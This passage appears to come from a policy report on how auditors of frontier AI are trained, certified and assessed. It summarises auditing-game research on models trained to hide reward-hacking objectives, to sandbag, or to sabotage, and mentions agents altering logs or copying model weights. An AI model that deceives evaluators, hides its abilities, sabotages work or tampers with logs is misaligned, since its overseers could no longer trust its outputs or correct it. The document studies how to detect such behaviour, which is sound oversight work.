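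Britain also has a precedent for a shared core with specialities. The Department for Business and Trade's *Core regulatory skills framework* (2026) is voluntary and open to all UK regulators, who can use it alongside their own specialist frameworks. It contains 20 core skills in five themes. At the highest level, the department expects leaders both to protect the public and to encourage economic growth and innovation. An auditor has no duty to encourage growth, and should still report in full a risk that a regulator with both duties may sensibly accept.

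General regulatory skill won't be enough to supervise a frontier developer. As von Knebel argues in *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, almost all the necessary expertise is inside the regulated companies, which can use this advantage to influence policy. This understates what METR and some government institutes can do, but the danger of companies influencing policy this way is real.

Teaching staff to use AI is easier than teaching them to question the companies that build it. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which brings together four British regulators, has run sessions where they share what they have learned about generative AI tools. This may help their offices work faster, but staff who use a chatbot well may still not know what to ask the company that built it.

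Regulators can leave some of the testing to outside auditors. A DRCF paper on algorithmic audits suggests that regulators could approve these auditors, make sure they get enough access, and act when an audit finds harm. Judging an auditor's work takes less technical skill than doing it, but considerably more than the basic level of a framework for civil servants requires.

### Public audit offices

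National audit offices check how governments spend money and run programmes. Their everyday methods are probably closer to an external auditor's than those of any other public body. INTOSAI Journal's *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms* describes a white paper that the audit offices of Norway, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK wrote because public auditors had little guidance on AI. Audits of machine learning algorithms are usually performance or compliance audits with parts of an IT audit added. The white paper has a catalogue of risks and tests, and a spreadsheet that guides the auditor through them. According to AI Standards Hub's *Auditing machine learning algorithms*, readers of the white paper need some knowledge of quantitative methods but not expertise in machine learning.

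This modest requirement is realistic because the models these auditors examine are easier to test than frontier models. When a model selects benefit claims for extra checks, for example, auditors can rerun it on 100,000 old claims. If it selects 8% of honest claimants born abroad but only 4% of those born in the country, they have found a problem worth reporting. The model has one task, and it doesn't refuse that task or respond differently because it is being tested. A frontier model can do thousands of tasks, and nobody has a set of 100,000 past cyberattacks with known correct answers to test it on.

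Public auditors also had limited experience with AI when they wrote the paper. Britain's National Audit Office says in *How to audit artificial intelligence models* that it was not seeing many cases of machine learning in government decisions. The five offices therefore relied partly on audits of conventional software and on pilot projects, according to the Bundesrechnungshof's *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*.

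IDI's *AI and Tech in Audit Challenge 2026 Announcement* (2026) covers both the use of AI in audits and audits of governments' own AI. IDI, which supports national audit offices, aims to develop auditors' competence, along with leadership, sustainable audit practices and coalitions with other groups.

Public auditors usually have a legal right to see a government's files, and they report to parliament. But that right doesn't necessarily extend to the training records of a company that supplies a ministry with an AI model. Access to those records may depend on the ministry's contract with the company.

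### Government institutes that test frontier models

For government scientists who test frontier models, training differs little from that of outside evaluators. Their evaluation guidance is meant for both groups, and an engineer who moved from Britain's AISI to METR would need little retraining in how to test a model.

The legal and political setting differs, however. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies data and AI, calls AISI's technical capacity world-class. But the institute finds that AISI relies on companies' voluntary cooperation and has no connection to regulatory action. The institute wants a dedicated regulator that could compel access for testing, set conditions for release and intervene when someone identifies harm.

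Such a law would also change what testers need to know. Evidence that convinces other scientists might not hold up in court, where the developer's lawyers would ask who handled the logs, whether anyone could have altered them, and when the company had a chance to respond. Police laboratories train their staff to answer questions like these, and AI testers would need similar training.

Budgets limit whom a government institute can hire. LawAI (2026) puts the annual budget of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the federal government, at roughly $10 million. That would pay fewer than 20 people at METR's top advertised salary, with nothing left for computing. METR raised commitments of about seven times that amount in six months.

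LawAI also points out that CAISI, the EU's AI Office and AISI each have an annual budget smaller than the €190 million that Meta reportedly offered one researcher. The comparison is somewhat unfair because a package that size may cover several years, but no public institute is going to outbid companies like Meta. Competition within government may also grow. *OPM Directs Agencies to Prioritize AI and Tech Hiring* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that federal agencies' staffing plans, due by 30 September, had to cover the recruitment of AI and other technology specialists. Institutes may do better to hire able beginners and train them, although some will leave for higher pay once they are good.

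State testers don't depend on a developer's fees, but the governments they work for may want the developer's investment or its help with defence. They need to be able to report a finding that embarrasses a minister as readily as one that embarrasses a company.

### One sentence in a system card

The differences are easier to see in a single document, such as a hypothetical system card reporting that the coding model failed all 50 attempts to take over a simulated company network.

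A procurement officer at a city council wants to buy the model to repair the council's software. He worries that it will delete or expose residents' records, and a low hacking score is not evidence about either risk. Good training would stop him from reading the score as proof that the model is safe in general. He should ask whether the model card describes the product on offer or only the model inside it. Then he can use the contract to cover what the card leaves out, such as notice of changes, logs that the council can keep, limits on which files the model can access, and who pays if it destroys them. If the seller won't answer, he can buy from someone else.

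An official at a regulator asks whether the sentence is true, whether it misleads and whether the law required the developer to disclose more. If the law allows it, she can order the developer to hand over evidence, but she has to know what to ask for. If she asks only for the results of the 50 attempts, she will learn that all 50 failed. If she also asks for the computing budget, she may learn that each run stopped at 10 million tokens, a tenth of what AISI allows on its own network simulations. She then has to hear the developer's explanation and reach a decision she can defend in court.

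The external auditor would have asked about the computing budget on the first morning. She wants to repeat a few runs with ten times as many tokens, because one success would disprove the claim. If the developer refuses, she can only report that the 50 failures don't support such a broad conclusion, or decline to sign.

So the regulator may have the power to get the decisive file but not know that it exists, even when an auditor without that power knows about it. One remedy is for regulators to let independent specialists help draft their requests for evidence.

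| | Officials who buy or use AI | Regulators | State testing institutes | Frontier auditors | Civil society monitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Improve a public service | Make organisations obey the law | Find out what models can do | Check a developer's claims | Inform the public |
| Object examined | A product for their own office | Companies and their use of AI | Models, sometimes before release | Models, systems and the company | Published documents, public products, people's accounts |
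| Technical depth | Basic for most | Enough to request and judge evidence | Deep | Deep across the team | Basic, with specialist help |
| Access | What the seller offers or the contract secures | What the law lets them demand | Largely voluntary in Britain | What the developer agrees to | Public material and sources |
| If someone withholds evidence | Buy elsewhere | Order disclosure, where the law allows | Negotiate and report the limits | Limit the conclusion or refuse to sign | Publish the gap and look for other sources |
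| Independence | From bidders | From regulated companies and, often, ministers | From developers, but not from government | From the developer, including its money and goodwill | From developers and from funders with a stake |
| Legal powers | Those of a customer | Often orders and penalties | None to compel access in Britain | Usually only what the contract gives | Those of any citizen |
| How someone assesses competence | Courses, self-rating and hiring tests | Hiring, and self-assessment of the whole office | Hiring and review of their work | No settled test yet | Mostly reputation |

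### What each side could borrow

An official who became an auditor or monitor would bring some useful habits. Someone who has managed public contracts knows how a loose definition can free a supplier from an obligation, and she would probably look for the exceptions in a safety framework before reading its commitments. Officials also write records knowing that a court, an audit office or a journalist with a freedom of information request may read them. They are used to hearing the other side before making a decision and giving reasons for it, which is much of what fairness to an audited company requires.

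A former official would need to unlearn the assumption that everyone involved wants the project to succeed. Cooperation is reasonable when a council and its supplier are trying to make the same software work, but it is less useful when a polite manager hands over the wrong version of a report. Training for former officials should therefore include practice in asking again and recording what they didn't receive.

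In return, public bodies could learn to read test results as auditors do. Procurement officers don't need to run hacking tests, but a short module on model versions, safeguards and computing budgets would help them see when a system card describes something other than what they are buying. In hiring, Kupor wants agencies to rely less on applicants' own accounts of their experience. *Job Aids for the Competency Based Position Classification and Qualification Standard*, by Hinton, introduces OPM's follow-up guidance on designing assessments. An agency could give applicants a system card with one serious omission and see who finds it.

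Governments could also measure whether their oversight of AI works. According to Horton (2026), in *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance*, the British government still lacks ways to do this. The repeat measurements in Gujarat suggest one approach. A second team could re-examine a random tenth of a department's AI approvals without seeing the original conclusions, then count the problems the first team missed. That count would be a better measure of the department's competence than the number of staff who completed a course.

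A large ministry could also help external auditors. Before buying a frontier model, it could require the developer to let an independent auditor see the logs behind the system card and publish a summary of the findings. This would give the auditor some of the leverage she lacks, and the ministry wouldn't need to employ its own hacking specialists. A small council spends too little to demand this, though several councils buying together might succeed.

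## How can competence be taught and tested?

Independent auditors can learn their work through jobs at evaluation organisations, research fellowships, university study or the certificate programmes of professional bodies. The certificate programmes have the clearest rules but are the least related to testing frontier models.

### Learning from people who already do it

In an apprenticeship, an evaluation organisation hires a beginner for her technical skill and she learns the rest beside experienced colleagues. She might start by reading transcripts of failed runs and repeating other people's tests before she designs her own. Her supervisor's judgement is the assessment. Apprenticeship suits a field that changes quickly, because she learns current methods from people who use them. But there are few supervisors, and they also pass on their blind spots.

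An auditor who works inside a developer also has to learn how that company builds its systems. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes checking whether people at a developer still understand the research that AI systems do for them. The auditors would need the same level of technical qualification as subject experts, followed by training in the company's architecture, private methods and standards. An outsider would need a long engagement, with access to source code and internal training materials. No general certificate could cover this company-specific knowledge. The paper also recommends that companies rotate their auditors, so the training would often have to be repeated.

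Fellowships give newcomers a period of research under a mentor. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) presents 56 models with planted bad behaviours, built so that researchers could compare auditing methods. Six of its eleven authors belonged to Anthropic's fellowship programme or to MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced AI safety researchers. This shows that fellows can do technical work that auditors need. It is less clear how well they could trace a release decision through a company's records. A fellowship run by a developer could also create ties that later limit which companies a fellow can audit.

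Universities teach the statistics and machine learning that auditors use, though a degree rarely involves questioning what a company says about itself. Some auditors come from less related fields. Shea Brown, who runs the audit firm BABL AI, was also teaching astrophysics when he helped found an association of algorithmic auditors in 2023. According to Semafor's *New group aims to professionalize AI auditing* (2023), the association planned a code of conduct, training curricula and eventually a certificate.

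It would be hard to prove that any of these routes produces better auditors. Even if former fellows found more flaws than other people, the programme might have selected people who were already better at finding them.

### What the certificates test

ISACA, an international association for IT auditors and related professions, offers the Advanced in AI Audit certificate (AAIA) to people who are already qualified. It accepts anyone who holds its main IT audit qualification, and certain accountants and internal auditors if they work in IT audit or advice (*How to get AAIA certified*). ISACA had earlier widened the list of accepted qualifications from three (*Six additional global credentials now included among prerequisites*).

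According to ISACA's *Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) Exam Candidate Guide*, the exam has 90 multiple-choice questions and lasts 150 minutes. Governance and risk make up 33% of the exam, AI operations 46%, and audit tools and techniques 21%. The pass mark is 450 on a converted scale from 200 to 800, so it doesn't correspond to a fixed percentage of right answers.

The syllabus includes sampling, testing techniques and threats specific to AI, all of which an auditor needs. But 21 of its 23 tasks begin with "Evaluate", as in evaluating a company's configuration management, and they don't specify what a good evaluation would contain. The bigger limitation is the format, because candidates choose the best of four answers, whereas the auditor of the imagined coding model would have to think of possible explanations for a low hacking score. Candidates also can't bring notes or a calculator, so working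 through a real test report in the exam would be hard.

ForHumanity, a non-profit that writes audit criteria for AI, awards its own auditor credential, which it calls the "gold standard", to people who pass a series of exams. All of them must take *Foundations of Independent Audit of AI Systems (IAAIS)*, a remote course on ForHumanity's own readings, certification scheme and audit manuals. The tracks ForHumanity lists include European data protection law, a children's code and New York City's rules on bias in hiring software. These are useful for auditing an employer's recruitment tool but have little to do with a model that attacks networks.

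Training companies also certify auditors of AI management systems. Certiprof claims that its programme cultivates "advanced analytical judgment". Its exam has 40 multiple-choice questions and lasts an hour.

| | ISACA's AAIA | ForHumanity Certified Auditor | Certiprof's ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | An existing audit or accountancy qualification | A required foundation course | Through a training partner or direct registration |
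| Content | AI governance, operations and audit techniques | ForHumanity's audit criteria, with tracks for particular laws | Auditing an AI management system |
| Assessment | 90 multiple-choice questions | A series of exams | 40 multiple-choice questions |
| Provider's claim | Recognition and higher pay | A "gold standard" | Rigorous proof of mastery |

None of these claims is evidence that holders audit better. ISACA's guide cites studies that rank its qualifications among the best paid in IT, but employers may be paying for a familiar name or for experience that holders already had. The guide also advertises outside accreditation for four of ISACA's older certificates, but not for the AAIA. A certificate like this could still be a reasonable start for someone who will check a developer's access controls or change records, though not for someone who will test its models.

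### Other ways to judge an auditor

Assessors can learn more by looking at an auditor's work than at her exam answers, though every method has a cost.

| Method | What the assessor learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exam | Whether she knows terms, rules and standard methods | Someone else has already framed the problem |
| Portfolio | What she has produced in real audits | She picks the best work, and much of it is confidential |
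| Supervised practice | How she works over months, including under pressure | Depends on one supervisor, who may like her |
| Planted-flaw exercise | How many known flaws she finds and how many false alarms she raises | Expensive to build, and hard to reuse once people know the answers |
| Re-performance | Whether a second auditor with the same access reaches the same conclusion | Both can be wrong |
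| Inspection | Whether her files support her conclusions | Can overlook what she never looked for |

A portfolio is more informative if the assessor picks a project from a full list of the auditor's past work and questions her about one decision in it. If she can't explain why a test stopped after ten attempts, a colleague may have made that choice. In supervised practice, a second supervisor could mark a sample of the work without knowing who did it.

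Planted-flaw exercises are the only method on the list in which the assessor knows the right answers and the auditor has to find the problem herself. AI researchers have run several of these exercises, which they call auditing games.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

In 2025, Anthropic gave four human teams a model with a hidden objective. Anthropic had trained it to exploit biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Such a model gives answers that score well whether or not they help the user.

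Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams discovered the objective. But *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, notes that success relied heavily on samples of the model's training data, and that the team without the data failed.

An assessor who saw only the results might have concluded that the fourth team was less competent, when it may have been just as good but failed because it lacked the data. The exercise can't establish which explanation is right, because only one team lacked the data. Even if the data made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team without the data.

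Later work with AI agents supports the explanation about access. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Anthropic researchers gave an AI agent the same challenge. It succeeded in 13% of single attempts and in 42% when the researchers pooled the findings of many attempts. Pooling helped because a single agent tended to fixate on its early ideas. Tools for searching the training data and examining the model's internal workings were key to success. The researchers had used this challenge to develop the agent, so the scores may overstate its ability.

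Researchers can repeat the exercise with one tool removed because an agent can start afresh each time, unlike a person, who would remember the answer.

### The later exercises

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) made the game harder in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Sandbagging means that a model hides its true ability. One team prepared five models, of which two sandbagged and three were benign but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to tell them apart. They classified only one model correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and mislabelling all three benign models as sandbaggers.

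The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer brought out the full performance of both sandbaggers, and the team identified the one it had missed. It still classified only two of the five models correctly, because some benign models also improved with training. An outside auditor could know this method and still be unable to use it. The AI Security Institute, which helped to run the exercise, points out that outside testers don't always have the access needed to train a model.

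An exercise in January 2026 went much better. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two benign ones. One human auditor used reports and transcripts from an automated auditing agent to classify all five correctly within two hours. The task was easier than finding sandbaggers because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide. The auditor, Sam Bowman, also does this job in Anthropic's real audits, so his result shows little about how an average auditor would do.

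AuditBench, published in February, provides the clearest evidence about tools. Its 56 models each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone, and in 58% when a second model wrote many passages for the target model to continue. The rate was only 22.3% with a tool meant to make the target more honest by altering its internal activity, partly because the target reported faults it didn't have.

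The investigator was the same model throughout, so the range from 22% to 58% reflects its tools rather than its underlying ability. Success also varied with the target, averaging about 51% across the tools on the easiest group of models and 22% on the hardest. An auditor who scores 50% on one exercise may therefore be less competent than one who scores 30% on another.

But an agent that has a tool may not use it well. In two-thirds of the runs that offered the basic form of the text-continuation tool, the agent never tried it. Sheshadri and colleagues also saw agents fail to form the right hypothesis from good evidence. Both are failures of skill that human auditors probably share.

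An examiner who wants to measure skill should give every candidate the same model, tools, data and time, and record these conditions with the score. The examiner could then run a second round with more access to see how much each candidate improves. Some candidates might do much better with access to the training data, while others might not know how to use it.

AuditBench's models are public, which makes them good for practice but poor for exams, and they cover only part of an audit. A fuller exercise would include a mock developer's records, with flaws such as an approval dated before the final test report or a log that an agent has altered.

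### Counting hits and false alarms

Take an invented exercise in which the examiner plants 20 flaws in such records. An auditor reports 17 flaws, and 14 of them are among the 20. Her result has two parts:

- **Recall**, the share of the planted flaws that she found: 14 ÷ 20 = 70%
- **Precision**, the share of her reported flaws that were planted: 14 ÷ 17 ≈ 82%

An auditor can raise her recall by reporting everything that looks slightly odd. If a second candidate reports 60 flaws and 19 of them were planted, his recall is 95% but his precision is only 32%. A developer would have to investigate 41 false alarms and might stop taking him seriously. In the first phase of the sandbagging exercise, the auditors' recall was 50% and their precision was 25%. AuditBench lets its agent make ten guesses and counts a success if any is right, so its success rates measure something closer to recall and don't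 penalise false alarms.

The examiner should check the three extra flaws before counting them as mistakes, because the mock records may contain errors that nobody planted. If two of the three are real, precision rises to 16 out of 17, or 94%.

Twenty flaws are also too few to separate auditors with similar scores. If the planted flaws are a fair sample of similar ones, the exact method used earlier for AISI's results gives a range of about 46% to 88% for the auditor's true recall, so another auditor who found 16 isn't clearly better. The flaws also differ in importance. If one of the six she missed is a successful break-in that disproves the developer's claim, she should probably fail, even if she caught many minor errors such as wrong dates.

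When an exercise asks candidates to find planted flaws, the examiner's choice of flaws determines which skills it tests. An examiner who has never considered that agents might alter logs won't plant an altered log, so the exercise won't reveal whether the candidate has considered it.

### What agreement between auditors shows

Assessors can check a real audit through re-performance, in which a second auditor repeats the work with the same access, ideally before seeing the original conclusions. They need a method like this because a real audit has no planted flaws to check the findings against.

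Imagine that auditors A and B each rate the same 50 controls at a developer.

| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 30 | 5 | 35 |
| A fails | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 35 | 15 | 50 |

They agree on 40 of the 50, or 80%. Some of that agreement would happen by luck, since both pass most controls. Cohen's kappa is a measure that allows for this. Each auditor passes 70% of the controls and fails 30%. If their ratings were unrelated, they would both pass a control 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and both fail it 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), so they would agree 58% of the time. Kappa is the agreement beyond that level, divided by the most there could be:

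κ = (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

The auditors agreed on 80% of the controls, but their kappa shows only about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. Kappa also depends on how common failures are. If both auditors had passed 40 controls and disagreed on the other ten, with each failing five, they would still agree on 80%, but kappa would be slightly below zero. Reporting the whole table is better than reporting either figure alone.

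Neither figure shows who is right. On each of the ten controls where A and B disagree, one of them must be wrong, so they make at least ten errors in their 100 ratings and their average accuracy can't exceed 90%. If they were also both wrong about every control on which they agree, their average accuracy would be 10%. The second case is unlikely, but a mistake that both auditors learned from the same course would count as agreement.

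Disagreements are often more useful. If A failed a control because she had asked for the raw logs and B passed it after reading a summary, the assessor has learned how each of them checks evidence. A third person with relevant expertise can examine the ten disputed controls and a sample of the agreed ones, since A and B may have made the same mistakes on those.

Re-performance is possible only if the original auditor keeps adequate records. Brundage and colleagues recommend that she record her procedures, evidence, criteria and the reasons for her main judgements. They also recommend pre-registration, which means writing down the questions, measures and standard of success before seeing any results. A second auditor can then tell whether the first changed her standard during the audit.

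### Inspecting auditors

The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of listed companies. Congress created it after accounting scandals at Enron and other firms. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar body for AI. It could set auditing standards, certify auditors, check the quality of audits and withdraw credentials.

An inspector from such a body might open the file on the coding model and look for the evidence behind each sentence of the conclusion. If the auditor wrote that she had repeated the company's tests, the file should contain records of those runs. This check would catch unsupported claims and skipped steps. It would be less likely to catch a flaw the auditor never looked for, because a poor test can still be well documented. Inspectors should repeat a small part of the technical work as well as read the file.

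Inspectors would need access to the developer's confidential material, so the audit contract has to allow inspection from the start. They would also need to be about as skilled as the auditors. Because the field is so small, many suitable inspectors will have worked for the organisation they inspect or for one of its rivals, and the inspection body would have to keep them away from those organisations' files.

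Brundage and colleagues also imagine a public tracker listing each company's stated policies, lead auditor and recent audit conclusions. A civil society monitor could use it to notice if a developer changed its auditor soon after a critical report.

### Testing values under pressure

A written exam can show whether a candidate knows that she should report an awkward finding, but not whether she would. ISACA requires its certificate holders to follow a code of ethics and can revoke a certificate after an investigation, but that helps only once somebody has noticed a breach.

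Assessors could include pressure on the candidate in an exercise. For example, an actor playing a manager gives the candidate a plausible reason for some missing logs and later mentions that the company will soon choose an auditor for its next model. The assessor checks whether the candidate tested the explanation, recorded the remark, and kept her finding in the final report. Candidates should know in advance that the exercise may include such pressure. They may behave better than usual because someone is watching, so one good performance isn't enough to show competence.

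Real audits also provide evidence of an auditor's values. An inspector can compare the draft sent to the company with the final report and ask about every finding that was removed or softened. Junior colleagues can say, in confidence, whether the lead auditor welcomed their doubts.

Honesty about uncertainty is easier to measure. In the sandbagging exercise, the auditors had to state how confident they were that each model was sandbagging. To win, they had to give at least 90% for each real sandbagger and no more than 50% for each benign model, and present evidence that a referee found clear enough. Across many exercises, an assessor can check whether about 90% of the claims an auditor makes with 90% confidence are true. If only 60% are, the auditor is overstating what she knows.

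### Testing teams and their tools

Frontier audits need many kinds of expertise, so a team whose members each score well can still produce a poor audit if they don't combine what they know. An examiner can test this by planting a flaw that shows only when two members' findings are put together. For example, the security tester can discover that an old account still has access to the model's weights, and the AI specialist can discover that the company's internal agents use that account. Either fact might look minor by itself, but the lead auditor should notice that together they mean an agent could copy the model.

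A team's result also applies only to the people who were in it. If the only biologist leaves, the organisation should have to show that it can still do biological audits before it accepts another one. Comparing teams would take many more exercises than anyone has run. Taylor and colleagues used a single team of auditors and say they can't estimate detection rates from it.

AI tools also complicate assessment, because auditors use them constantly and most exams forbid them. ISACA requires remote candidates to hold up a mirror to show that nothing is hidden around their screen. Such rules make sense for testing knowledge, but an exam without AI tools can't show how well someone supervises an AI assistant.

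The sabotage exercise suggests what to look for. The automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts but exposed only one of the three saboteurs by itself. It had usually marked the incriminating transcripts correctly, but lost them when it combined thousands of results into a summary. The human auditor found the other two saboteurs by reading some of the transcripts with the highest scores for worrying behaviour.

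An examiner could give candidates a set of transcripts and an AI-written summary that omits a serious one. Candidates would fail if they accepted the summary or ran out of time trying to read everything. Each candidate could also do one task with the AI tool and another of similar difficulty without it. A large gap between the scores isn't necessarily bad, but an employer should know about it, because the company being audited may not allow that tool on its premises. The certificate should name the tool and its version, since a result with one model may not hold for the next.

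### When a credential should expire

O*NET OnLine's *Certification*, an entry in a US government-sponsored database of occupations, says that AAIA holders renew every three years through continuing education, without another exam. ISACA requires ten hours of AI training a year, starting in the calendar year after certification, and gives people five years after passing the exam to apply for the certificate. Someone who passed in 2025 could therefore become certified in 2030 based on what she knew in 2025. At the pace Gomez and colleagues describe, one major model release every 110 days, a developer would have released about 16 models in those five years.

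Ten hours of training may be enough to keep up with changes in the law, but it is unlikely to be enough to maintain the skills needed to test frontier models. Attendance also doesn't show that a person has learned anything.

Brundage and colleagues recommend rechecking each part of a company as often as that part tends to change, and the same principle would work for auditors' skills. Record-keeping and fairness to the company change slowly, so the part of a credential that covers them could last five years. The part on elicitation and agent testing might last one year and end with a short practical exercise on a recent model. These periods are guesses, and an oversight body could adjust them by checking how quickly auditors' scores fall on newer models.

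Frequent renewal would be easier for small organisations if the practical exercise were free, remote and only a few hours long, and if recent audit work that had passed an inspection could replace it. An auditor whose credential lapses during an audit could finish the audit under the supervision of someone with a current credential.
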